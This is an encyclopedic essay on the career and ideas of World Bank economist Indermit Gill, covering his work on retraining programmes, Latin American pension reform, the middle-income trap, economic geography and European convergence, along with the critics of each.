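# Indermit Gill: career and ideas of a World Bank Chief Economist

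## Education and early work on labour markets and pensions, 1981 to 2004

Indermit Singh Gill, born in 1961, is a development economist who spent most of his career at the World Bank, ending as its Chief Economist. He and Homi Kharas, a colleague at the Bank, coined the term "middle-income trap" for the idea that countries can escape poverty and then stall before becoming rich. Gill joined the Bank in 1993, left in 2016 for Duke University and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and returned in 2021. He retired at the end of August 2026, and Michael Kremer took the post on 1 October. Many profiles, including the Brookings Institution's *Indermit Gill* and the World Bank's *Indermit Gill*, still present him as the serving Chief Economist.

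Most of the dates below come from a curriculum vitae, the Brookings Institution's *Indermit Singh Gill*.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1985–1989 | Lecturer, University of Chicago |
| 1989–1993 | Assistant professor, State University of New York at Buffalo |
| 1993–1996 | Economist, Poverty and Social Policy Department, World Bank |
| 1996–1999 | Senior, then principal, country economist for Brazil |
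| 1999–2002 | Lead economist for human development, Latin America and the Caribbean |
| 2002–2004 | Sector manager and economic adviser, Poverty Reduction and Economic Management |
| 2004–2007 | Economic adviser and acting chief economist, East Asia and Pacific |
| 2007–2008 | Director, World Development Report 2009 |
| 2008–2013 | Chief economist, Europe and Central Asia |
| 2013–2016 | Director for development policy, Office of the Chief Economist |
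| 2016–2021 | Professor at Duke University; nonresident senior fellow at Brookings |
| 2021–2022 | Vice President for Equitable Growth, Finance and Institutions, World Bank |
| 2022–2026 | Chief Economist, World Bank |

### The Bank and its income classes

The World Bank lends to governments of developing countries, on easy terms to the poorest, and publishes research and statistics about their economies. In *Looking back, looking forward* (2026), an interview with OMFIF, a London finance think tank, Gill described the Bank's core mandate as economic growth, job creation and poverty reduction.

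The Bank has several chief economists at any one time. The Chief Economist of the whole institution, who is also Senior Vice President for Development Economics, runs its research and data arm and advises its president. A regional chief economist ranks below that and is the senior economist for one part of the world. Gill was chief economist for Europe and Central Asia more than a decade before he got the top post.

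The Bank publishes much of its thinking in flagship reports, large studies of a single question, each written by a team under a named leader. The best known is the annual World Development Report. The Bank's regional units also produce flagship reports, and Gill co-wrote two for Latin America, in 2001 and 2003.

Every July the Bank also sorts countries by gross national income per person, in US dollars. According to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), the classes that apply until June 2027 are low income (up to $1,175), lower-middle ($1,176 to $4,635), upper-middle ($4,636 to $14,375) and high (above $14,375). One middle-income economy can therefore have twelve times the income per person of another. The labels help determine which countries can get cheap loans. A country's label can also change because its statistics were revised. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?*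 (2026) attributes Togo's promotion from low income mainly to a census that cut the population estimate by 11.7 percent.

### Delhi, Chicago and the thesis

Gill earned a bachelor's degree in economics at St. Stephen's College, Delhi, in 1981 and a master's at the Delhi School of Economics in 1983. He then went to the University of Chicago, where he earned a second master's in 1985 and a doctorate in 1989. Gary Becker chaired his thesis committee, and Robert Lucas, Sherwin Rosen and Robert Willis sat on it.

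Becker had done much to develop the theory of human capital, which treats a worker's skills and knowledge as an asset. People pay for this asset through fees and the wages they give up while studying, and the return comes later as higher pay. In the 2026 interview with OMFIF, Gill recalled that development economics joined the mainstream at about the time he finished his doctorate, partly because Lucas, himself a macroeconomist, "made it OK for the best macroeconomists" to work on it. Gill was describing a former teacher, but his account fits what he did next, which was to apply the ordinary tools of labour and insurance economics to the problems of poorer countries.

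The thesis was titled "Technological change, education and obsolescence of human capital". New technology can raise or lower the value of what people know. Educated workers tend to master unfamiliar methods faster, so when methods change quickly, employers may pay them more and the return to schooling rises. But rapid change may also shorten the time that skills specific to one method stay valuable. A machinist with ten years' experience on one kind of lathe loses much of the value of that experience when the factory switches to another kind.

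In *Human Capital Responses to Technological Change in the Labor Market* (1989), the labour economist Jacob Mincer described a 1988 paper by Gill with the same title as the thesis. Gill had used US survey data on full-time workers to calculate the share of workers at each level of schooling in 28 industries, then compared those shares with each industry's productivity growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Where productivity grew faster, workers with more than a high school education made up a larger share of the workforce and high school dropouts a smaller one. The share of workers with only a high school diploma was unrelated to productivity growth. In 1989 Gill also reported that highly schooled employees got a better return on their education in industries with faster technological change.

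Productivity growth here means the growth in output that remains after subtracting the growth of capital and labour. Mincer pointed out that recessions and economies of scale can also affect that remainder. The figures already adjusted labour for its schooling, so the calculation did not itself create the link to education. However, a comparison across industries does not show whether education influences productivity growth or the reverse.

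The other half of the question was how fast old skills lose their value. Mincer's paper reported no estimate of this by Gill, but it included two other relevant results. Ann Bartel and Frank Lichtenberg had found that industries with newer equipment used more educated workers, but the effect was not significant for workers over 45, whose schooling was older. Mincer's own data suggested that industries hire educated people while a technology is new and rely more on training about a decade later, once the technology has become routine.

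Gill taught at Chicago from 1985, first undergraduates and then, in 1989, business students. That year he moved to the School of Management at Buffalo as an assistant professor of finance and economics, and he stayed until the World Bank hired him in 1993.

### Does retraining work?

When a skill loses its value, the obvious public remedy is to teach the worker another one. By the 1990s, governments were spending heavily on such efforts. In 1992 the mostly rich member countries of the OECD spent between 0.1 percent (Japan) and 2.6 percent (Sweden) of national output on programmes for the unemployed, and Eastern European governments were spending on a similar scale. Gill, by then a country economist in Brasília, reviewed the results of retraining with Amit Dar, another World Bank economist. *Evaluating Retraining Programs in OECD Countries* (Dar and Gill 1998) covered eleven evaluations of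 programmes for workers who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs and eleven of programmes for the long-term unemployed.

It is hard to know how retrained workers would have fared without the course. After a shipyard in Uddevalla, Sweden, laid off about 2,000 people in 1985, more than 90 percent of those who finished retraining found work or became self-employed. But Volvo was setting up a plant in the same town, and without a comparison group, nobody can say how much the training helped. Dar and Gill put no weight on evaluations that lack such a group.

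The cleanest test is a lottery, in which evaluators assign applicants at random to training or to a control group and later compare their jobs and wages. But people who lose the lottery may buy training elsewhere, cautious people may not apply, and evaluators cannot run a lottery for a programme that has already finished. The alternative is to construct a comparison group afterwards and adjust for differences in age, schooling, sex and region. Some statisticians also try to correct for traits that surveys do not record, such as motivation, but Dar and Gill thought these corrections gave arbitrary answers. They preferred matched pairs, which compare trainees with the untrained people most like them.

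This preference is open to question, because matching can account only for recorded traits. Dar and Gill cited Robert LaLonde's 1986 finding that after-the-fact methods gave significantly different results from randomised experiments. But if more motivated workers are the ones who sign up, the error makes training look more effective than it is, and the measured results were still poor.

For both the long-term unemployed and people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, retraining was generally no better than help with job search at getting them back to work or raising their pay, and it cost two to four times as much. In Buffalo, where car and steel plants closed in the early 1980s, job search services cost $850 a person and retraining cost $3,300. Results were somewhat better for the long-term unemployed, but uneven. In El Paso, Texas, one experimental programme raised women's earnings by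 slightly more than it cost but had no effect on men's.

In Hungary, where the Bank had helped collect proper data, the estimated benefit of retraining depended heavily on the method. A raw comparison suggested that retraining significantly raised a person's chance of finding a job. Adjusting for observable differences between the groups reduced the gain to 6 percent and showed no increase in earnings. Dar and Gill calculated that the programme, at about $900 a trainee, would need more than 30 years to recover its costs. It may need even longer, since a retrained worker can take a job that someone else would otherwise have had.

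Dar and Gill advised governments to start with modest pilots, test them rigorously and reserve retraining for the people it demonstrably helped. They noted more encouraging results from Mexico and did not claim that retraining always fails. A later review, *Impacts of Active Labor Market Programs*, summarises the early surveys in much the same way, saying that labour programmes were no panacea but that well-designed ones could help some workers. It adds that nearly all of the evidence came from industrial countries, which limits its value for advising poorer ones.

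### Latin America's pensions

Gill worked on social security reform in Brazil and, from 1999, on human development across Latin America. His main work from those years was *Keeping the Promise of Social Security in Latin America* (2004), written with Truman Packard of the World Bank and Juan Yermo of the OECD. The book reviewed two decades of pension reform and asked whether workers, as opposed to finance ministries, were better off.

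Under the old pay-as-you-go systems, contributions from today's workers paid today's pensioners, and a formula set each pension. In 1981 Chile switched to individual accounts that workers paid into and private firms invested, and the pension depended on what the account had accumulated. In 1994 the World Bank turned this approach into a general doctrine with three "pillars", which were a public one against poverty, compulsory private saving, and voluntary saving on top. By 2003 eleven more Latin American countries had adopted some version or were adopting one. Mexico and Bolivia moved all workers to the new accounts, Peru and Colombia let new workers choose between the old and new systems, and Costa Rica kept a large public scheme and added accounts to it.

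Gill and colleagues found several gains: pension debt fell relative to national output in most of these countries, subsidies from poorer to richer workers shrank, and pension funds' assets roughly doubled as a share of output between 1998 and 2002. But governments could still reach the savings in private accounts. During its 2001 crisis, Argentina made the funds take on more of its increasingly risky bonds and eventually confiscated their bank deposits.

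Coverage, the share of workers who belong to a formal pension scheme, was the great disappointment. It had stalled at about 63 percent in Chile, 46 percent in Mexico, 23 percent in Costa Rica and 11 percent in Peru. Coverage was lowest among the poor. In Peru, 25 percent of working-age people in the richest fifth of the population contributed, compared with fewer than 2 percent in the poorest fifth.

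Many people stayed out of the pension systems because they worked in the informal economy, where neither worker nor employer pays contributions. Several countries, including Chile and Peru, did not require the self-employed to join. For the young and the poor, high compulsory contributions competed with more urgent needs. Fees also put people off. For an average Chilean who retired in 2000, commissions and insurance premiums had equalled 28 percent of contributions, and for someone on the minimum wage nearly 33 percent. Surveys suggested that many Chileans deliberately paid in just long enough to qualify for the state's minimum pension and then stopped, while many Peruvians, where they were free to choose, preferred to invest in housing and in their children.

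The three authors based their advice on a theory of insurance by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, Gill's old thesis chair. Pooling risk works best for rare losses. If 5 people in 100 will each lose $1,000, everyone can buy full protection for about $50. If 95 in 100 will lose it, the premium is about $950 before administrative costs, and a person might as well save. As people live longer, years without earnings become almost certain, so the three argued that people should save for them. Poverty in old age becomes less common as countries develop, so they wanted society to pool that risk.

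Gill and his colleagues therefore argued that governments should give far more attention to a basic pension against poverty. Compulsory saving accounts should cost less, spread their investments more widely and, in many countries, be smaller. This departed from the Bank's own doctrine. They saw large compulsory accounts as a way to manage the transition from overgenerous public schemes, and remarked that following the 1994 report would have meant recommending sizeable accounts for the United States, while following their own reasoning would not.

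Supporters of private accounts said that workers would contribute more willingly if each pension depended on the worker's own payments. Nicholas Barr, and Peter Orszag with Joseph Stiglitz, the Bank's Chief Economist from 1997 to 2000, objected that a public pay-as-you-go scheme can tie benefits to contributions just as closely. The book replied that public schemes rarely do so in practice, because politics and ageing disrupt the benefit formula. It also cited Packard's study of 18 countries from 1980 to 1999, which found that individual accounts had raised participation, after allowing for income and the business cycle. But the effect was small, and the book acknowledged that a better-designed public scheme might have achieved the same. The objection therefore largely stands, at least for countries able to keep benefits tied to contributions in a public scheme.

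Gill and his colleagues judged the reforms a success in many respects, provided that governments treated them as a step towards something better. But Guillermo Perry, the regional chief economist who had guided the study, said the failure on coverage made it "premature to call the reforms a success". His comment appeared in the Bank's press release, which GlobalMarkets carried as *Keeping the Promise of Social Security in Latin America* (2004).

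Gill returned to the subject in *What Can Countries in Other Regions Learn from Social Security Reform* (Gill, Ozer and Tatucu, 2008), which summarised the advice as low payroll taxes, solvent governments and reasonable insurance against poverty in old age. He and his colleagues cautioned that Latin America's lessons are hard to apply elsewhere, because mismanagement had bankrupted large pension systems in Argentina, Chile and Mexico before their populations grew old. Latin American governments later revised the individual accounts themselves. Kritzer, Kay and Sinha examine this second round of change in *Next Generation of Individual Account Pension Reforms in Latin America*.

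## An East Asian Renaissance and the middle-income trap

From 2004 to 2007 Gill was economic adviser and acting chief economist for the World Bank's East Asia and Pacific region. His main work from those years was *An East Asian Renaissance* (2007), the World Bank book that made the term "middle-income trap" known. Gill and Kharas wrote it with seven co-authors: Ekaterina Vostroknutova, Radu Tatucu, Mona Haddad, Edward Mountfield, Gaurav Datt, Milan Brahmbhatt and Deepak Bhattasali.

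Sources disagree about when the term was coined. In *The middle-income trap turns ten* (2015), Gill and Kharas wrote that they introduced it in 2006, while the Bank usually gives 2007. The dates could both be right if they coined the term while preparing the book, for which they and a colleague, Hariharan, wrote a background paper in 2006.

The book updated *The East Asian Miracle*, a 1993 Bank study that had credited the rapid growth of eight Asian economies to sound economic fundamentals, openness and good government. That study left out China. Since then, a financial crisis had hit the region in 1997 and 1998, tens of millions of people had moved to cities, and China had become the centre of Asian manufacturing.

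The region's early export growth had relied on clothing, footwear and textiles, but as China rose, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines were losing this kind of labour-intensive work to it. In 2004 income per person was about $1,400 in China, $2,500 in Thailand and almost $5,000 in Malaysia. The Philippines, at $1,100, was poorer than China, so high wages are a less convincing explanation for its losses than for those of Thailand and Malaysia.

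*An East Asian Renaissance* used Latin America as a warning. In the early 1970s, Latin America's eight largest middle-income countries had an average income of about $5,000 per person, roughly the same as Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan taken together. The five Asian economies then became rich, while the Latin American average hardly moved for three decades. By the early 2000s, China, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand had caught up with it. The comparison shows that countries can start with similar incomes and end far apart. But the book selected the five Asian economies because they had succeeded, so the comparison cannot show how likely either outcome is for a country such as Thailand.

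### The squeeze and the way out

Gill and Kharas (2009) summarise the argument in *Gravity and Friction in Growing East Asia*. When people in a poor country leave unproductive farm work for factories, output rises, and low wages allow the factories to undersell foreign rivals. Eventually the supply of cheap labour runs down and wages go up. Poorer countries then take over the mature industries, where the technology is familiar and producers compete on cost. Rich countries keep the new industries because they have the skilled workers, institutions and track record. A middle-income country's wages are too high for it to compete in mature industries, and it is not yet good enough to compete in new ones. It can go on buying machines, but each additional machine adds less output than the last.

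The two economists likened such countries to sailing ships becalmed in the "horse latitudes", whose crews threw horses overboard to lighten the load.

*An East Asian Renaissance* proposed economies of scale as the way out of the trap. Suppose a car part requires $10 million for design and tooling, plus $5 per unit for labour and materials. A factory that makes one million parts spends $15 on each, while one that makes ten million spends $6. A rival with cheaper labour might need only $4 per unit for labour and materials, but if it sells one million parts, each still costs $14. A large producer in a narrow line of business can therefore pay higher wages and stay competitive. To reach that size, a country's firms have to specialise and sell across borders.

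Gill and Kharas found signs that this was already happening. East Asia excluding Japan was losing world market share in products such as shoes and clothes, whose unit cost stays the same at any volume, and gaining share in machinery, instruments, and iron and steel, whose unit cost falls as volume rises. Parts and components made up 80 percent of its electrical machinery exports. China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Japan imported eight to ten times as much from within the region as the size and distance of their trading partners would predict.

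The evidence is mostly indirect because economies of scale are hard to measure. Low tariffs and wage differences could also lead firms to spread production across several countries, and the two economists offered scale as one explanation for this pattern.

Growth of this kind also favours cities over villages and graduates over everyone else, whereas the earlier boom in simple manufacturing had spread its gains widely. About two million people a month were moving to East Asia's cities. Inequality had risen since 1990 in every middle-income country of the region except Thailand. These countries had joined the world economy and then a regional one. They now had to connect their poorer provinces to their cities, a subject Gill took up again in the 2009 World Development Report.

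Governments also had to drop policies that had once worked. Special economic zones help when roads and power are poor elsewhere, and a cheap currency helps pull workers out of farming, but both do more harm than good once the country has passed that stage of development. But if a country turns to high technology too early, its workers may lack the skills for the new jobs. Gill and Kharas called the timing "an art, not a science". That admission makes the theory hard to refute, because one can always say that a stalled country moved too soon or too late.

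### What economists mean by a trap

The phrase spread quickly, and in May 2015 a Google Scholar search returned more than 3,000 articles that used it. Its meaning remained unsettled. *At the Threshold* (Imam and Temple, 2024), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, quotes a suggestion that the idea is "just sufficiently nebulous that it could not be disproved".

Gill and Kharas originally described the middle-income trap as a squeeze between competitors, a claim about what a country can profitably sell. Many later economists used the term for a statistical pattern in which growth slows more at middle incomes than at other levels. Some of them look for an absolute level of income at which this happens, while others, including Imam and Temple, look at income relative to the leading economy, usually the United States. A slowdown may have nothing to do with a squeeze, since the debt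 crises of the 1980s and 1990s also stopped growth in many middle-income countries.

In 2015 Gill and Kharas stressed that the term had been as much a criticism of economics as a description of countries. Standard growth models explained how poor countries grow by accumulating capital, and newer ones explained how rich countries grow through ideas, but economists had no reliable theory to guide a government from the first kind of growth to the second. Evidence against a statistical slowdown does not refute this criticism.

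### Does the trap exist?

The most quoted figure on the middle-income trap comes from *China 2030* (2013), which the World Bank wrote with a Chinese government research centre. Of 101 economies that were middle-income in 1960, only 13 were rich by 2008. This shows that few countries get from middle income to rich in half a century, but not that catching up is harder at middle income than at other levels. A country that began at 10 percent of US income in 1960, and whose income then grew 1 percentage point a year faster than that of the US, would have reached only about 16 percent after 48 years. It would count among the failures even though it never stalled.

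By the World Bank's income classes, 34 middle-income economies have become high-income since 1990. According to the Bank's *Middle Income Trap Hinders Progress in 108 Developing Countries* (2024), more than a third of them benefited from integration into the European Union or from newly discovered oil. Together the 34 have fewer than 250 million people. The Bank raises its high-income threshold only in line with inflation, so a country can cross it without gaining on the United States.

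In *Transitioning from Low-Income Growth to High-Income Growth* (2014), David Bulman, Maya Eden and Ha Nguyen measured each country's income relative to that of the United States and found no level between low and high income at which growth was unusually weak. Countries that became rich had grown fast throughout, while those that failed to become rich had tended to grow slowly at every level. This undermines the idea that middle-income countries are especially prone to stall. But they also found that the factors associated with growth differ between low and high incomes, which supports Gill and Kharas's advice to change strategy along the way.

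Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers proposed a simpler explanation for slowdowns in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014). They compared countries' growth in one decade with their growth in the next and found only a weak relationship. Very fast growth seldom lasts and usually falls back towards the world average. A boom may well end after carrying a poor country to middle income, and an observer who looked only at such countries would conclude that there was a middle-income trap.

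Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian made the most direct challenge in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (2021). Using several sets of national income data, they found slow convergence since the mid-1990s, with income per person growing faster in poorer countries than in richer ones. They also found that middle-income countries had grown faster than both poor and rich ones since the mid-1980s, and therefore considered the debate about a trap out of date. Their data do not cover the slow growth of the 2020s.

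Imam and Temple asked how long it takes to get out of the middle-income range, rather than whether a trap exists. They sorted countries into bands by income relative to the United States and recorded which moved up, moved down or stayed over each five-year period. They set the bands so that a country gaining steadily on the United States would take the same time to cross each intermediate one. This lets the middle be compared with earlier stages, which a simple count of successes does not. They used the frequency of each outcome to calculate the average time a country needs to get from one band to another, including any setbacks.

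Setbacks can greatly delay a country's rise to high income. Suppose there are only three income bands, and a middle-income country has a 10 percent chance of becoming rich in any five-year period. If it can never fall back, it will take 50 years on average to become rich. If it also has a 5 percent chance per period of dropping into the low band, from which the chance of climbing back is 10 percent per period, the average rises to 75 years, even though the odds of moving up have not changed.

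Imam and Temple used data for 145 countries from 1950 to 2015, with more than 1,800 recorded transitions, and found little movement between income bands and no long-run convergence. In agreement with the sceptics, they also found little evidence that leaving the middle-income band is uniquely difficult.

When Imam and Temple divided output into its sources, they found that poorer countries were catching up in capital relative to output and in human capital but, worryingly, not in productivity, the measure Gill had used in the 1980s to compare American industries. Building factories and schools had kept incomes rising, which hid the lack of progress in how well countries used them. Countries can't keep catching up this way once they have the factories and schools. Imam and Temple concluded that a trap may become increasingly apparent in the coming years.

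This projection assumes that the odds of moving between bands stay as they were. The two economists said it could fail if better-educated workers eventually raise productivity, or if convergence has changed for good, as Patel and his colleagues argue. On the evidence to 2015, the sceptics are right that middle-income countries did not face an unusual barrier, and the case for a trap now rests mainly on productivity.

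### From second thoughts to the 3i strategy

In 2015, Gill and Kharas looked back at East Asia, Latin America and Central Europe and wrote that they would have paid more attention to demography, entrepreneurship and external institutional anchors. An ageing country has fewer workers to support its growth. Entrepreneurs introduce new products and methods, but models based on accumulating capital hardly include them. An anchor is an outside body whose rules hold a government to its reforms, as the European Union's rules did for the Central European countries that joined it.

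The missing theory took longer. The Bank devoted its World Development Report for 2024 to the trap while Gill was Chief Economist. Somik Lall led the team, Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago was its academic lead, and Gill provided overall guidance. The World Bank's *Making a Miracle* (2024), the report's overview, starts from the same weakness that Imam and Temple found. If middle-income countries differed from the United States only in physical and human capital, their output per worker would be 71 percent of the American level, but it is 21 percent. With the same capital and skills, they therefore produce only about 30 percent as much as the United States.

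The report recommends a "3i" strategy of investment, infusion and innovation. A low-income country should concentrate on investment in roads, power, factories and basic schooling. At lower-middle income it should add infusion, which means bringing in technology and business methods from abroad and spreading them through the economy. At upper-middle income it should add innovation and begin to improve on the world's best technology. The income classes are only a rough guide to the timing, which depends on the structure of the economy.

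South Korea is the main example. Its income per person was below $1,200 in 1960. In the 1960s the government increased public investment and encouraged private investment. In the 1970s and 1980s it gave firms tax credits for the royalties they paid on foreign technology, and the family-owned conglomerates copied what they could, mostly from Japan. Under one contract, Nippon Electric had to supply a Samsung company with drawings, specifications and software on request. As the Korean firms caught up, foreign firms became less willing to help, and the government moved its support to research and development. Meanwhile, universities trained more specialised engineers and managers. By 2023 income per person was about $33,000.

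World Bank economists contrast this with Brazil, which in 2001 put a 10 percent tax on payments for foreign intellectual property and used the money to subsidise innovation at home. Patent applications rose, but the patents were low quality and irrelevant to world markets. In 1980 a Brazilian worker produced 40 percent as much as an American worker, and a Korean worker produced 20 percent as much. By the late 2010s the Brazilian figure had fallen to 25 percent and the Korean figure had risen above 60 percent.

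The tax cannot explain all of that divergence, because it came two decades after the starting date. In 2009, Gill and Kharas had pointed to the hyperinflation that followed in the 1980s. Korea's example is also hard to follow, because a government that copies the sequence may not be able to reproduce the administration that carried it out. In the July 2026 interview with OMFIF, Gill named South Korea as one of the countries that had used export incentives, import restrictions and wage subsidies well, but said that these policies often go wrong because they create vested interests.

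The report explains why countries get stuck between stages using Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, in which new firms and products drive out old ones. In the version that Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt formalised in 1992, newcomers make the improvements and displace established firms. Akcigit and William Kerr later allowed established firms to innovate as well. The resulting policy is to expose large companies to competition, without attacking them or protecting small ones because of their size. Similarly, a country that keeps women or minorities out of good jobs wastes skills it needs for infusion. Research cited in the report attributes up to 40 percent of US growth between 1960 and 2010 to declining discrimination by sex and race.

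The report's sequence gives policymakers more to work with than the 2007 book did. It is harder to establish that following the sequence causes success, because the report's leading cases, South Korea, Poland and Chile, all reached high-income status, and Poland also benefited from the European Union's market and rules.

### Six percent, and how long it takes to leave it

In the interview with OMFIF, Gill said that income per person in the median middle-income economy was about 6 percent of the US level in the 1970s or 1980s and was still about 6 percent in 2024. According to the report's overview, the median has stayed below a tenth of the US level since the 1970s, which is consistent with Gill's figure but not precise enough to confirm it.

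The median can also stay flat while individual countries advance. If economists redraw the middle-income group each year, successful countries leave at the top and poorer ones enter at the bottom, as China did in 1997 and India in 2007. This may partly explain why Gill's figure looks so much bleaker than the convergence that Patel and his colleagues measured.

Even steady catching up takes a long time. As an illustration, take a country at 6 percent of US income whose income per person grows by 4 percent a year, while that of the United States grows by 1.5 percent. To reach 30 percent of the US level it must multiply its relative income by five, and the time needed is

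ln(5) ÷ ln(1.04 ÷ 1.015) ≈ 66 years.

At 6 percent growth it would take about 37 years, and at 3 percent about 110.

China has grown fast enough to shorten the wait for high-income status. Gill told OMFIF in July 2026 that it "has broken through the middle-income trap". He also called China the largest upper-middle-income country, so he cannot have meant that it was already rich by the Bank's definition. He credited China with high investment, despite much waste, and with four decades of opening to foreign companies and knowledge. He was less impressed by its record on innovation, and doubted that many of the steps it had taken in the past ten years were helping. He also wanted China to free its markets for capital, land and labour. By the standard of the 3i strategy, China has yet to complete the last stage, innovation, so his statement is better read as a forecast.

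In Gill's view, India is moving from investment to infusion, but more slowly than China or South Korea did, except in digital services. Its trade is still rather restricted, and he wanted the country to be much more ambitious about bringing in foreign technology. He thought India could quadruple its income per person over the next couple of decades, which would require growth of about 7 percent a year.

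## Economic geography, Europe and the years at Duke and Brookings, 2007 to 2021

Gill had seen growth in East Asia benefit cities and coasts more than the countryside. In 2007 he became director of the World Development Report for 2009, which examined that problem worldwide. He had written on the subject before, in a 1983 article on migration within northern India listed in his Brookings curriculum vitae. The team included Truman Packard, who had worked with him on pensions, and Somik Lall, who would later lead the 2024 report on the middle-income trap.

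### Density, distance and division

In the World Bank's *World Development Report 2009*, Gill's team described economic geography in three dimensions. Density is output per square kilometre. Distance is the time and money it takes to reach places where output is concentrated, so a bad road increases it. Division means the border barriers that hold up goods, capital, people and ideas. Density matters most within a city or district, distance within a country, and division between countries.

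The leather trade of Kano, in northern Nigeria, involves all three. In 1990 the Kano area produced 35 times as much per square kilometre as Nigeria as a whole, so a tannery there can find workers and hides. But most buyers are in Europe. Moving the leather about 1,000 kilometres to Lagos, past roadblocks and robbers, costs more than $1,200 for a 30-ton trailer, and getting it onto a ship takes 26 days. The exporter then faces foreign rules and a shifting exchange rate.

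Production clusters partly because of the economies of scale that Gill and Kharas had stressed in East Asia. Firms near each other can also save money by sharing suppliers and a pool of workers. Skilled people gain from being near each other too. Of the 100 largest American metropolitan areas, the 25 with the highest share of graduates in 1990 attracted new graduates at twice the rate of the other 75 over the next decade. Concentration therefore tends to increase as countries get richer. The most productive 5 percent of the land generates 27 percent of national output in Ghana, 31 percent in Poland and 39 percent in New Zealand.

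Living standards follow the opposite pattern. In the most prosperous areas of developing countries, households consume almost 75 percent more than similar households in lagging areas. In Canada, Japan and the United States, the gap is less than 25 percent. Gill's team concluded that growth will be uneven but everyone can benefit, because people move towards opportunity and governments can pay for schools and clinics in the places they leave. In Malaysia, the gaps between states' poverty rates widened between 1970 and 1976, then narrowed as poverty fell everywhere. Infant mortality fell more in slower-growing states.

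The historical record is more direct evidence of how regional gaps change than a comparison of Ghana with New Zealand, which cannot show that Ghana will follow the same path. The record is also less comforting, because the gaps typically widened, stayed wide, and narrowed slowly only as income per person approached $10,000. In Canada and France, they lasted for more than 70 years.

### Which policy comes first

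Gill's team thought governments were too quick to offer tax breaks and subsidies to firms that moved to poor regions. They proposed starting with "institutions", meaning policies that apply everywhere, such as schooling, health care, security, clean water and rules for land and labour. If people are still too far from markets, governments should add infrastructure to connect them. They should offer incentives for particular places only where language, class or some other division also keeps people from moving.

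India needed all three. More than 400 million people lived in its poor central states, including about 60 percent of India's poor. For decades, the government had tried to bring industry there with cheap finance and preferential licences, but the region had remained far behind. Under the team's ordering, India would first improve land and labour markets and provide decent basic services in every state, so that people who left would be healthy and educated enough to find good work. It would then build highways, railways and telecommunications to connect the poor states with the prosperous ones.

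Because linguistic and class divisions discouraged migration, India would also use incentives to support jobs where people already lived. These should go to farming and related industries, since factories that depend on big clusters or foreign markets would struggle there. The team thought China could rely mainly on institutions, because its poorest provinces were thinly populated and people could move to the coast. Brazil's poor northeast was crowded, but language and class did not divide it from the rest of the country, so Brazil needed better connections as well as institutions, but few special incentives.

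In *Regional development policies*, Gill (2010) defended the ordering against reports for the European Union and by the OECD that favoured investing directly in lagging regions. He called these reports "kind-hearted and well intentioned" but unrealistic, and held up Ireland as the example to follow. Ireland received about €17 billion in European funds up to 2003. It spent heavily on education and training throughout the country but concentrated infrastructure spending on Dublin and the roads linking it to other regions. In 1977 income per person was about $9,000 in Ireland, Greece and Spain. By 2002 it was $27,500 in Ireland and close to $15,000 in the other two, and economic activity within Ireland had become much more concentrated.

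Ireland is weak evidence for the ordering, because it also used low corporate taxes to attract American companies, whose profits inflate its national output. OECD economists replied to Gill in *Why policies may need to be place-based in order to be people-centred*, published on VoxEU. They agreed that good institutions should come first, but reported that regions with incomes at or below 75 percent of their national average had contributed 44 percent of the OECD's growth between 1995 and 2005. They also reported that only 45 percent of metropolitan regions had grown faster than their country.

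These figures show that rich countries can get a lot of growth from places outside their biggest cities, though not that regional programmes caused it. The OECD economists also noted that the benefits of concentration level off as a country develops. This makes Gill's ordering more convincing for India than for the Eastern European countries he was recommending it to in 2010.

### The geographers' objection

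Academic geographers were harsher. In *The World Development Report 2009 ‘reshapes economic geography’*, Rigg, Bebbington and colleagues complained that Gill's team had ignored generations of work in their field, though they admitted that the complaint was partly sour grapes. They also objected that the team had largely set aside the social and environmental effects of crowding into cities, and that its categories were so crude that they put Singapore and Laos in the same group.

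Their strongest objection was about power. In the Peruvian Andes and the Guatemalan highlands, they argued, people are poor because those in charge took their land and used racism to keep them out of politics. Groups that benefit from this will resist reform, however well economists design it. A government may also have good reason to spend money on a wronged region even if the money would produce more growth elsewhere. In 2008 Peru's government tried to free up rural land markets, much as Gill's team recommended. Indigenous organisations led a strike that closed much of the Amazon, and the government backed down.

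Deichmann, Gill and Goh (2010), in *World Development Report 2009*, answered that officials, development professionals and researchers had generally welcomed the framework, except for some economic geographers. In *Texture and tractability* (2011), the same three economists argued that learning from other countries means finding common patterns, which requires simplification. They added that recent studies of particular cities, countries and regions had fitted local detail into the framework. Andrés Rodríguez-Pose, a sympathetic geographer, described his colleagues' reaction in *Economic geographers and the limelight* (2010) as protecting their turf and considered the team's diagnosis accurate.

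The need to simplify is a good answer to the complaint about crude categories but a poor one to the objection about power. Dominant groups exclude others in many countries, so even a simple framework could include this pattern. Omitting it makes the first step of the ordering, good institutions for everyone, look easier than it is.

### Europe's convergence machine

In 2008 Gill became the Bank's chief economist for Europe and Central Asia, just as the financial crisis reached the region. In January 2012 he and Martin Raiser, another World Bank economist, published *Golden Growth*. Several euro countries were by then in a debt crisis and many Europeans were calling for a new economic model, but Gill and Raiser thought Europe should repair the one it had.

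They argued that its great achievement was to take in poorer countries and make them rich. According to the report's overview, *Restoring Europe’s lustre*, consumption per person from 1970 to 2009 grew by about 4 percent a year in the poorer parts of Europe and 2 percent in the richer parts. At those rates, a country that starts at half the level of its rich neighbours would catch up in about 36 years. Outside Europe, only East Asia had seen much convergence.

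Gill contrasted this with the middle-income trap. In the World Bank's *Europe’s ‘convergence machine’ has helped hundreds of millions prosper* (2012), he said the few countries outside Europe that had recently become rich were "fortunate", like those that found oil, or "ferocious", like the East Asian tigers. More than a dozen European countries had become rich, and "they just needed to be disciplined".

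The machine worked through trade and capital. Western companies such as Volkswagen and Renault moved production east and made local firms like Škoda and Dacia more efficient. Western banks bought or opened banks there. Within the European Union and among the candidates to join it, countries that borrowed more grew faster. This fits the theory that capital should flow to poorer countries, where it is scarce and can earn more. Among emerging economies outside Europe, the faster-growing countries tended to lend abroad or borrow less. Belarus and Ukraine, which were not on the path to membership at the time, followed the same pattern as those economies.

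This suggests that the Union's rules made poor countries safer places to invest. But countries with better prospects may have been more likely both to attract capital and to get into the Union.

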